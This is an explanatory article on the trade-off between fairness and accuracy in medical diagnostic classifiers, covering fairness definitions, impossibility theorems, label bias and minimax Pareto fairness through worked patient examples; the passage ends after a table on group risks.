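# Fairness and accuracy in medical diagnostic classifiers: measuring the trade-off and whether it can be reconciled

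## How accuracy and fairness are measured in diagnostic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that uses patient data, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph, a few blood results or a whole hospital record, to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Developers train the model on data from patients whose diagnoses doctors have already recorded, then test it on different patients. A hospital might use its estimates to decide who needs a scan, who should see a specialist, or whose X-ray a radiologist should read first.

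A classifier that performs well on average can still perform worse for some groups of patients. To check for this, researchers split the test patients by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, age or ethnicity, and compare the model's performance between the groups. The disparity is the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays and counted how often the models labelled an ill patient healthy. In the one collection with records of ethnicity and insurance, this mistake was more frequent for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

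The obvious response to a fairness gap is to change the model until the gap closes. Whether that makes the model less accurate depends a good deal on which definitions of accuracy and fairness are used, since each has several.

### From a risk score to a diagnosis

Most classifiers output a risk score between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. The model then flags patients at or above it as probably ill and clears the rest. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as an example, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without. It cleared the other 316, 20 of whom had cancer.

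Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a classifier flags, here 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 296 out of 460, or 64%. Overall accuracy is the share of all patients that it classifies correctly, here 79%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

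A 10% threshold for major surgery is based on a judgement about harm. A surgeon who operates at that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and so treats one missed cancer as being as harmful as nine false alarms. Clinicians consulted by the ADNEX researchers considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Overall accuracy does not reflect this judgement, because it counts every mistake equally.

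Two further measures describe the score itself, before anyone picks a threshold. One is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a classifier scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave it at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the model would miss every cancer.

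Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of disease. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the disease. ADNEX ranked women well but underestimated their risks, and the test group had 23% more cancers than predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, which left the ranking unchanged but raised sensitivity and lowered specificity at the 10% threshold. Calibration matters for fairness because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still underestimate risk in one of them, in which case a single threshold will miss more of that group's disease.

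### Definitions of fairness

Most work on medical images uses group fairness, which means equality of some performance measure between groups of patients. Three versions come up constantly.

- Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, whoever is ill.
- Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity across groups.
- Equalised odds requires equal sensitivity and equal specificity across groups.

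The last two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their running example of lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In diagnosis, it means that people who are ill have the same chance of being flagged for treatment. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, clinical studies that measure fairness most often use one of these two criteria.

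Demographic parity is poorly suited to diagnosis because diseases are often more common in one group than in another. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) gives an example of two groups of 20 patients, with 8 ill in the first and 4 in the second. A perfect classifier flags only those 12 patients, which is 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it fails demographic parity. It passes equal opportunity because its sensitivity is 100% in both groups. To satisfy demographic parity with 12 flags, it would have to flag six patients in each group, missing two ill patients in the first and wrongly flagging two healthy ones in the second. Hardt and colleagues add that demographic parity does not protect the group it is meant to help, since a classifier can select the right people in one group and random people in the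 other, and still pass if the percentages match.

A weakness of equal opportunity is that it leaves out healthy patients. In the chest X-ray models that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested, the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, a pattern that could result from a threshold set too high for those groups. Equal opportunity covers only the difference in missed disease, while equalised odds also covers the difference in false alarms.

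Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires that similar patients receive similar predictions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise. Suppose d(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different patients x and y are for the task in hand, and M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for patient x. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of patients,

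D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means that if two patients are 0.05 apart, their chances of a flag can differ by at most five percentage points. The hard part is d. Somebody has to decide which differences between patients matter medically, and Dwork and colleagues expected that to come from outside, for instance from a regulator. They mention a cardiology project that searched for similar patients using heart ultrasound, heart sounds and physicians' reports, but even that did not supply the measure they needed. This is probably one reason why individual fairness is rarer in medical studies than group fairness.

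A classifier that gives every patient the same result satisfies all of these criteria, even though it is useless for diagnosis. Its flag rates, sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups, and it treats similar patients identically.

Minimax fairness means choosing the model that minimises the largest loss in any group, instead of making the losses equal (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020, *Minimax Group Fairness*). A useless model can't satisfy this as easily as it can satisfy a requirement for equal losses. "Loss" here can be the overall error rate, the rate of missed disease, the rate of false alarms or some weighted mixture, and the choice affects the result. A gap between groups is acceptable under this criterion if closing it would not help the worst-served group.

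### Two thousand patients

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A classifier has a specificity of 90% in both groups, so it raises 90 false alarms in each. Its sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, so it misses 10 ill patients in A and 30 in B. It classifies 1,780 of the 2,000 patients correctly, an overall accuracy of 89%.

Suppose a developer has to equalise sensitivity and does it by lowering group A's sensitivity to 70%, the same as group B's. The classifier then misses 20 more ill patients, all in group A, and nobody in group B benefits. Overall accuracy falls from 89% to 88%.

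This is levelling down: reducing a disparity by making the better-served group worse off while helping nobody. By the two figures that a fairness study would typically report, it looks like a bargain, one point of accuracy for a gap of 20 points. (The example holds specificity fixed. In a real model, raising the threshold for group A would also clear some healthy patients, so accuracy might fall by less than a point, or even rise.)

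The developer could instead lower the threshold for group B until its sensitivity reaches 90%. That finds 20 more ill patients but, in this example, also lowers specificity in group B to 80%, which adds 90 false alarms. The table compares these options with a classifier that calls everyone healthy. Its last column counts each missed patient as nine false alarms, using the weighting behind the ADNEX threshold for illustration.

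| Classifier | Ill patients missed (A, B) | False alarms (A, B) | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity gap | Weighted errors (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 30 | 90, 90 | 89% | 20 points | 180, 360 |
| Group A lowered to 70% | 30, 30 | 90, 90 | 88% | 0 | 360, 360 |
| Group B raised to 90% | 10, 10 | 90, 180 | 85.5% | 0 | 180, 270 |
| Everyone called healthy | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 90% | 0 | 900, 900 |

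Of the four classifiers, the one that never detects disease scores best on overall accuracy and the sensitivity gap. Only 10% of patients are ill, so overall accuracy depends mostly on the results for healthy people and changes little even when ill patients are badly harmed. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) similarly note in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that when fewer than 1% of people have a rare cancer, a model that never predicts it is more than 99% accurate.

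Even without the useless classifier, levelling down is more accurate than levelling up, at 88% versus 85.5%. In this example, raising group B's sensitivity would be the more accurate option only if it added fewer than 40 false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this is why levelling down happens so readily. Equal opportunity requires the two groups' sensitivities to match but doesn't specify the level, and developers then usually pick the most accurate model that meets this requirement. The way to match them that loses the least accuracy is to change the diagnoses the model is least confident about, from negative to positive in the worse-served group and from positive to negative in the better-served one. Raising the worse-served group's sensitivity to match the other's without lowering the latter would mean changing predictions the model is more confident about, which would reduce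 accuracy further. Real methods therefore tend to help one group while harming the other. The pure case in the second row is a simplification, though tests on chest X-rays have found models that come close to it.

Researchers often compare models with a Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The term causes confusion because authors use different objectives. Excluding the useless classifier, the original and levelled-down models are both on the front when the objectives are accuracy and fairness, with fairness measured by the sensitivity gap. The model that helps group B is not, because the levelled-down model has the same zero gap and higher accuracy. If the objectives are instead the two groups' weighted errors, the model that helps group B is at least as good as each of the others for both groups, and it alone is on the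 front. Minimax fairness would choose it too, since its worst-served group has 270 weighted errors, compared with 360 or more in the other models.

### Two conflicts that are easy to confuse

In the example, fairness conflicts with accuracy because both ways of closing the gap lowered the share of correct diagnoses. There is also a conflict between one fairness criterion and another, which would exist even if overall accuracy didn't matter.

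Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the central result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. No risk score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal average scores across the two groups, both among ill patients and among healthy patients, unless the disease is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. The requirement of equal averages is the version of equalised odds that suits scores.

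The proof is short. Say that a group has N patients, m of them ill. Write x for the average score of its healthy patients and y for the average score of its ill ones. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of ill patients, so

(N − m)x + my = m.

Divide by N, write p for the prevalence m/N, and rearrange:

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

Equalised odds requires healthy patients to have the same average score in both groups, and ill patients to do so as well. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its prevalence. If prevalence differs between the groups, a classifier can meet both requirements only by giving every healthy patient a score of 0 and every ill patient a score of 1. Suppose prevalence is 10% in one group and 20% in the other, and ill patients average 0.6 in both. Calibration then forces the healthy patients' average to about 0.04 in the first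 group and 0.10 in the second, so healthy people in the second group appear more than twice as risky. Removing that difference requires giving up calibration or letting ill patients' average scores differ between the groups.

The argument applies to any score, however it is computed, so a better algorithm can get around it only by approaching perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect.

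A developer could settle for calibration and equal sensitivity alone. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration*, again using average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. If the worse-served group's model cannot be improved, the best available method is to replace the individual predictions of a random share of the better-served group with that group's average risk. The scores stay calibrated and the averages match, but this mathematically optimal method is again a form of levelling down, because some patients lose a useful prediction.

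Fairness can conflict with accuracy even when fairness criteria do not conflict with each other. In the 2,000-patient example, both groups have a prevalence of 10%, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply, but closing the gap still reduced accuracy. In the 40-patient example, prevalence differed, but a perfect classifier was calibrated and satisfied equalised odds without losing accuracy. The theorem concerns conflicts between fairness criteria, so a paper that cites it as proof that fair diagnosis must be less accurate is mistaken.

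### Where developers can intervene

Developers can try to close a gap before or during training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by collecting more images from a group with few patients or by sampling that group more heavily. In-processing changes the training objective. A developer might add a penalty for unequal error rates, or train a second model to predict the patient's group from the features the classifier has learned and reward the classifier when the prediction is wrong.

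Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its outputs, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. It takes the least effort of the three methods, is the easiest to analyse, and produced the third row of the table. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe its limits. Separate thresholds can equalise both sensitivity and specificity only where the groups' ROC curves cross. To equalise them at any other point, the developer has to randomise some predictions, which deliberately worsens the model for one group. Thresholds are also unreliable for small groups, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups are defined by sex, age and ethnicity together.

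Researchers disagree about whether narrowing a gap between groups has to make a diagnostic classifier less accurate. Some hold that it does when groups differ in how common a disease is or how hard it is to detect, and they argue for measuring the lost accuracy openly and deciding who should bear it. Others attribute the trade-off to the data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that labels from clinical records may already contain doctors' own underdiagnosis, in which case accuracy against those labels is a poor guide to how well a model detects disease. Poor methods may also be responsible, because a model that loses accuracy under one technique might keep it under a better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to measuring fairness as equality between groups and would instead require every group to reach a minimum standard. Published results are mixed. Ricci Lara and colleagues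 found imaging studies in which every group gained and others in which every group lost, but most often, improving results for the worse-served group made them worse for another.

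## A theorem on when equal error rates cost accuracy

Published results on whether equal error rates cost accuracy are mixed, partly because the answer depends on the data researchers use to measure accuracy. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved that if a disease is harder to detect in one group than in another in the data a developer has, equalising the rate of missed cases makes the classifier less accurate on those data for at least one group. They also proved that there are always other, "ideal" data on which the same fair classifier is also the most accurate one.

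The theorem assumes an unlimited number of patients and a separate classifier for each group, the best that the data allow. Small samples and poor training methods therefore can't explain a loss of accuracy, so any accuracy still lost by equalizing error rates is due to the data themselves.

### Separability

Imagine a blood marker that tends to be higher in ill patients. Some healthy people have high levels and some ill people have low ones, so the two distributions overlap, and no threshold can sort the patients in the overlap reliably. Dutta and colleagues use the term separability for how far apart the two distributions are, and they measure it by Chernoff information. If P₀(x) is the distribution of the marker among a group's healthy patients and P₁(x) its distribution among the ill, then

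C = −min log ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u dx,

where the minimum is over values of u between 0 and 1. The integral measures overlap. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical, which makes C zero and the marker useless. As the distributions move apart, the integral shrinks and C grows.

In a group with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the most accurate classifier's rates of missed cases and false alarms are both at most e^(−C). The exact rates are often much lower, but this upper limit is easier to calculate and compare. For two bell curves of the same width, C = d²/8, where d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

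Under Theorem 1, if C is the same in both groups, the most accurate classifiers for the two groups have the same limit on missed cases, which Dutta and colleagues count as fair. If C is lower in one group, the most accurate classifiers have different limits, and any pair of classifiers that equalises them is less accurate than the best available for at least one group.

A group's best classifier balances its two kinds of error, with both limits at e^(−C). Moving the threshold lowers one limit and raises the other, and the higher one dominates the total error. If two groups have different values of C, their limits on missed cases differ at these balance points, so making those limits equal requires moving at least one group's threshold away from its balance point.

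### The theorem in error rates

Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with exam scores, but the example applies equally well to a blood marker. Healthy patients average 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, while ill patients average 4 in both groups. All four distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is ill. The Chernoff information is 9/8, or 1.125, in group 0 and 16/8, or 2, in group 1.

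The best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at 2.5 for group 0 and 2 for group 1. (The paper prints 1.5 for group 0, but its distributions give 2.5.) Ill patients have the same marker levels in both groups, so equalising missed cases means using the same threshold for everyone. The table shows three ways to do this, but the third is not in the paper.

| Thresholds (group 0, group 1) | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Total error | Total error, both groups |
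|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2 (most accurate) | 6.7%, 2.3% | 6.7%, 2.3% | 6.7%, 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 2, 2 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 15.9%, 2.3% | 9.1%, 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 6.7%, 0.6% | 6.7%, 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.32, 2.32 | 4.6%, 4.6% | 9.3%, 1.0% | 7.0%, 2.8% | 4.9% |

With the most accurate thresholds, group 0's rate of missed cases is nearly three times group 1's, even though ill patients' levels have the same distribution in both groups. The gap arises because healthy patients have higher levels in group 0. This raises that group's most accurate threshold, so more of its ill patients fall below it.

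Lowering group 0's threshold to 2 closes the gap by finding more disease, but raises the group's total error from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising group 1's threshold to 2.5 instead is levelling down, and increases that group's error from 2.3% to 3.7%. Dutta and colleagues get this second option when they choose a fair classifier by minimizing the larger of the two groups' error limits. The option that adds the fewest errors overall is a threshold of about 2.32 for both groups, which leaves each with more errors than before.

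A doctor might still prefer the second row. For every 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients in group 0, the classifier then finds 44 more cases but raises 92 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the weighting behind the ADNEX threshold. But the conflict remains under this weighting, because the best thresholds also change. They fall to about 1.77 and 1.45, at which the classifier misses 1.3% of ill patients in group 0 and 0.5% in group 1. The gap is smaller, but closing it still means moving at least one group away from its best threshold.

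The assumption that half of each group is ill matters more. In an appendix, Dutta and colleagues show that a group's most accurate threshold rises as the disease becomes rarer. If two groups both have group 1's marker distributions, but 10% of one group is ill and 20% of the other, the most accurate thresholds miss 7.3% of cases in the first group and 4.9% in the second, although the marker separates ill from healthy equally well in both. So equal separability removes the conflict only if the disease is equally common in both groups, or if the researcher gives ill and healthy patients equal total weight.

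### How large the cost can be

The table also shows that a small correction reduces accuracy only slightly. In group 0, a patient with a marker level of 2.5 has a 50% risk of disease, so flagging and clearing that patient are equally likely to be wrong. At a level of 2, the risk is only 18%, so a flag is wrong 82% of the time. Each further reduction in the threshold therefore lowers accuracy by more than the last.

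Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, turned this into a general formula for how much accuracy the best possible classifier would lose at each level of fairness a regulator might demand. The loss is zero up to the level that the most accurate classifier already reaches. Beyond that, it depends on which patients' results the constraint changes and how far each one's risk was from the original threshold. A constraint that changes only borderline results reduces accuracy only slightly. Menon and Williamson stress that the loss is inherent in the problem, so a better training method can't remove it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this work to several attributes at once, such as sex and age, and shows that the best fair classifier is still the ordinary one with an adjusted threshold for each patient.

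In the worst case, fairness can cost everything that the classifier had to offer. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that in some populations no classifier with equal sensitivity across groups is more accurate than one that gives every patient the same answer. One of their examples translates into 160 patients who take a yes-or-no test:

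- In group 0, 60 patients test negative, 27 of whom are ill, and 20 test positive, 15 of whom are ill.
- In group 1, 40 patients test negative, 30 of whom are ill, and 40 test positive, 32 of whom are ill.

The most accurate classifier flags everyone except the patients in group 0 who test negative. It classifies 110 of the 160 patients correctly (69%), but its sensitivity is 36% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. If sensitivity must be equal in both groups, the most accurate classifier flags all 160 patients. It is correct for 104 of them (65%) and does not use the test result.

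This population is extreme, because the test is poor and even a negative result in group 1 leaves a 75% risk of disease. Pinzón and colleagues also proved that a fair classifier can be more accurate than the constant one whenever each group has some patients with a risk above 50% and some with a risk below it. If the patient data fully determine the diagnosis, fairness and accuracy don't conflict, as with the perfect classifier in the 40-patient example. The result therefore shows that requiring fairness can make a classifier useless in some populations, but it doesn't show that hospitals are close to that extreme. Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether such populations must already be unfair in some sense.

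### Data on which the conflict disappears

For Theorem 2, Dutta and colleagues started from the fair classifier that keeps group 1's threshold at 2 and uses the same threshold for group 0, and asked what data would make it the most accurate classifier. In the example, it becomes the most accurate when the average for group 0's healthy patients moves from 1 to 0. Those patients then match group 1's healthy patients, the best threshold for both groups is 2, and the total error is 2.3% in each.

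The general recipe leaves the distribution of ill patients alone and replaces the healthy distribution P₀(x) with one proportional to

P₀(x)^(1−w) P₁(x)^w,

where w is negative, which pushes healthy patients away from ill ones. In the example w is −1/3. Dutta and colleagues proved that a suitable w always exists when one group is less separable than the other.

The theorem holds by construction, so the fact that ideal data always exist isn't evidence that real patients follow the ideal distributions. Suppose the marker reads too high in healthy patients from group 0 because the manufacturer calibrated the device on group 1. The ideal data would then describe what a better device would measure. If those patients really do have higher levels, the same formula produces the same ideal data, but the data don't describe any real patients. Dutta and colleagues assume the first situation, where the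 underlying reality contains no conflict and the measurements are noisier for one group. They also acknowledge that the ideal data are not unique, and suggest choosing the version closest to the real data.

A threshold of 2 raises false alarms in 2.3% of group 0's healthy patients in the ideal data, but in 15.9% of the group's real healthy patients. A hospital that judged the classifier by the ideal data would overlook 136 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy patients in that group. This would be a mistake if the disease really is harder to see in one group. For example, younger women more often have dense breast tissue, which can hide tumours on a mammogram, and correcting the records would not change what the image shows.

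### When the diagnoses are wrong

Dutta and colleagues assume that every recorded diagnosis is correct, so in their model the bias can only be in the measurements. The better-known argument for reconciliation is about biased labels. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan pointed out that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models but then score those models against the same labels. When Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias under controlled conditions and accounted for label bias in the scoring, the tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared.

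Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true diagnoses, even from biased records. In a made-up example, a hospital has 2,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group is ill, and the best possible classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both. Doctors recorded every diagnosis in group A correctly, but in group B they recorded a random half of the 500 ill patients as healthy.

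The best classifier would flag 500 patients in group B, 450 of them ill. Only 225 of those 500 are recorded as ill, so flagging them looks wrong more often than right. A model trained to match the records therefore does best by clearing everyone in group B.

Now suppose the developer requires equal sensitivity, measured on the same flawed records. A model that clears everyone in group B finds none of that group's recorded cases, so it would have to clear everyone in group A too, which would add 800 errors. The best classifier meets the requirement. Because the doctors missed cases at random, the 250 cases they recorded are a representative sample, and the classifier finds 225 of them, or 90%, the same rate as in group A. It also has the fewest errors against the records of any model that meets the requirement.

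| | Model trained to match the records | Same, with equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against recorded diagnoses | 85% | 83% |
| Accuracy against true diagnoses | 77% | 90% |

A researcher with only the records would report that fairness cost two points of accuracy. In fact it gained 13.

Equalised odds would fail here, because the hidden cases in group B count as healthy and make the best classifier's specificity look like 63% instead of 90%. Equal opportunity works over a wide range of conditions. Blum and Stangl prove that it recovers the best classifier if group B makes up no more than a third of the patients and that classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. This holds however many of group B's cases the doctors missed, provided they recorded some.

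The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to defend in a hospital. The first is that doctors miss cases at random. They probably miss subtle cases more often than obvious ones, so the recorded cases would be the easier ones. A model's sensitivity in group B would then look higher in the records than it is, and equalising the recorded figures would leave group B worse served. The second assumption is that the best classifier makes errors at the same rate in both groups and that the disease is equally common in both. If the best classifier were right 80% of the time in group B and 90% in group A, requiring equal sensitivity would rule it out.

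This result and Theorem 1 can both be true largely because of that second assumption, which rules out the difference between groups that creates the conflict in Theorem 1. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to any distribution of patients and any class of models, but only where the most accurate classifier is already fair on the true data. The label-bias argument therefore shows that an apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy may come from biased labels, but it does not resolve conflicts that exist in the true data.

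### Tests of the label-bias argument

Testing the argument on real data requires a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, and few exist. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one on school performance, training models on the biased labels and scoring them against both sets. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the biased labels, as usual, but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. *ABCFair* also reports that the methods with the best apparent trade-off did worse against the unbiased labels. The closest medical equivalent would be a set of X-rays with both the original labels and a careful second reading by radiologists.

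*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments of Wick and colleagues, with less favourable results. It separates label bias from selection bias, which arises when some kinds of people are missing from the data, and finds that nearly all the fairness methods in those experiments failed under selection bias. It also finds that reweighting the training data, a common form of pre-processing, corrects selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl had proved that, under their assumptions, reweighting can correct either bias alone but not both together.

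*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests the idea on models that outline structures in images. When the images reveal a subject's group, biased labels mostly harm that group's results. When they don't, the errors can affect every group, and a comparison between groups may miss the problem. Fairness objectives did no better than ordinary training, and the paper warns that they can cause levelling down. These results don't contradict the proof, because outlining a structure is a different task from deciding whether a patient is ill. But they are a reason not to assume that recovery is automatic.

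### Adding a measurement

Theorem 3 is the most useful of the three for a hospital, because it doesn't require anyone to know the ideal data. Dutta and colleagues proved that an extra measurement increases a group's separability exactly when it carries information about the disease that the existing measurements lack. Formally, the condition is

I(X′; Y | X, Z = 0) > 0,

where X′ is the new measurement, Y the diagnosis, X the existing data and Z the group. A second marker that doctors could calculate from the first adds nothing, however strongly it correlates with the disease.

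In the example, group 0 gets a second marker that averages 1 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, and that varies independently of the first. Used alone, this marker would misclassify 31% of patients even at its best threshold, but adding it raises group 0's Chernoff information from 1.125 to 1.25. The group's lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error when its miss rate equals group 1's falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

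So equalizing error rates still reduces accuracy, but by less. Group 0 would need seven independent markers of this strength to match group 1's separability of 2. The calculation also assumes data from unlimited patients. A model with a limited training set can learn noise from an extra measurement.

Testing one group more than another is a burden, as Dutta and colleagues recognise. They reply that patients who report pain would rather have further tests than be dismissed, and that a hospital can offer the extra measurement to everyone. If everyone takes it, though, diagnoses may improve just as much for the better-served group, leaving the gap in place even though both groups benefit. That would be progress under minimax fairness, but it might not be under equal opportunity.

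The best evidence that better data can help both accuracy and fairness comes from outside medicine. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million US property sales to test models that value homes for taxation. Adding property features made most of the models more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness there meant not overtaxing cheaper homes, which is different from equal sensitivity. Smith and colleagues agree that a trade-off is unavoidable in theory once nobody can improve the model for the worst-off group, but most tax assessors are far from that point because they use sparse data and simple methods. A diagnostic model that works from a detailed scan may have less room to improve.

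### Finding the cause in real data

The theory is harder to apply because a developer can't always tell from the data which situation a hospital is in. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compares measurement bias, where the records misstate the facts, with historical bias, where the records are right but past inequality has made the groups differ. The two leave very similar patterns in the data but call for different remedies. In the paper's experiments, adjusting a finished model's scores worked as long as the labels were free of measurement bias. The paper also found that the loss of accuracy varied with the type of bias and was sometimes negligible.

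Limited data can also produce a gap between groups. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) contains a result similar to Theorem 1, in which unavoidable errors force a trade-off. It also covers problems where every label is correct and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. Any training method that learns from a limited number of examples will still perform unequally across groups on at least one of these problems. A gap therefore doesn't prove that the labels are biased or that the disease is harder to see in one group. *No-Free-Fairness* concludes that guaranteeing fairness always requires some assumption about the problem, even when the data are clean.

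A developer can estimate how large the unavoidable loss of accuracy is. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) presents a method that uses soft labels, which give each patient a probability of disease instead of a yes or no. A hospital might get them by asking several radiologists to read the same scan. If the model's accuracy is well below the estimate for its level of fairness, the training method is probably at fault, and a better one could improve accuracy, fairness or both. The paper includes a proof that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, but this depends on the probabilities being right. If the radiologists all tend to overlook the disease in the same group of patients, collecting more readings won't correct the estimate.

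## Minimax Pareto fairness, tested on intensive-care deaths and skin lesions

Minimax fairness requires only that the worst-served group do as well as possible, so it doesn't call for levelling down. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) works out what this criterion requires and how to train a model that meets it, then tests the method on hospital records and skin images. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose sharply, from 19% to 73% in the intensive-care data. However, most of that gain came from predicting a rare outcome more often and had little to do with age or ethnicity.

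### Group risks as separate objectives

Martinez and colleagues start without any fairness score. For a classifier h and a group a, they define the group risk as

r_a(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | A = a],

which is the average loss ℓ over that group's patients, where X is a patient's data, Y the diagnosis and A the group. ("Risk" in this sense means loss, not the chance of having a disease.) Their usual loss is the Brier score: the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened, added up over the possible diagnoses. For a yes-or-no diagnosis it runs from 0 to 2, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.5.

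The method treats each group's risk as a separate objective. A classifier is on the Pareto front if no other classifier lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Martinez and colleagues say that such a classifier does "no unnecessary harm", and they pick the one on the front whose highest group risk is lowest.

Their case against insisting on equality is Lemma 3.2. Let h* be the minimax classifier, and let h_ER be any classifier with equal risk in every group. Let h*_ER be a version of h* that someone has deliberately worsened, until every group's risk matches the worst one. Then for every group a,

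r_a(h_ER) ≥ r_a(h*_ER) ≥ r_a(h*).

The equal-risk classifier gives every group the same risk, which can't be below the worst group's risk under h* because h* has the lowest worst-group risk available. Every group's risk under h* is at or below that worst risk, so no group is better off under the equal-risk classifier than under h*. If a policy demands equal risks anyway, a hospital can train h* first and then worsen it for the better-served groups, which Martinez and colleagues describe as a decision for policymakers.

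The lemma concerns only equality in the loss that the developer chose to minimise. A classifier with equal sensitivity across groups can still have unequal Brier scores, and it might do better than h* for one of the groups.

With two groups, choosing the point on the Pareto front of group risks with the smallest gap gives the same result as choosing the one with the lowest worst risk. The results can differ with three or more groups, because a change might narrow the gap by raising both the highest and the lowest risk, yet still be Pareto efficient if it lowers the risk for a group in between.

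### From weights to a classifier

To find classifiers on the front, Martinez and colleagues give each group a positive weight μ_a, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimise the weighted sum of risks:

minimise Σ μ_a r_a(h).

Every solution lies on the Pareto front of group risks. Conversely, each point on the front comes from some set of weights if the loss is convex and averaging the predictions of two permitted classifiers gives another permitted classifier. Large neural networks come close enough to meeting the second condition because they can approximate almost any function. One can then find a fair classifier by searching over a few weights.

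Theorem 4.2 gives the best classifier for any weights, assuming unlimited data:

h(x) = Σ μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ μ_a p(x|a).

This is a weighted average of the groups' own disease probabilities for a patient with data x. A group counts for more if its weight is high or if patients with data x are common in it. Each group's Brier risk splits into two parts. The first is the risk that would remain even with the best classifier for that group alone, which no training method can remove. The second is the risk added by sharing a classifier, which equals the average squared distance between the group's own best predictions and the shared ones.

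Suppose two groups are the same size, and every patient has the same value for the only feature the classifier sees. The classifier must then predict the same chance of disease, q, for everyone, although 20% of patients in group 0 are ill and 60% in group 1. For a group with disease frequency p, the classifier's risk is 2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)².

| Prediction q | Weights (group 0, group 1) | Risk, group 0 | Risk, group 1 | Mean risk |
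|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 (lowest mean) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

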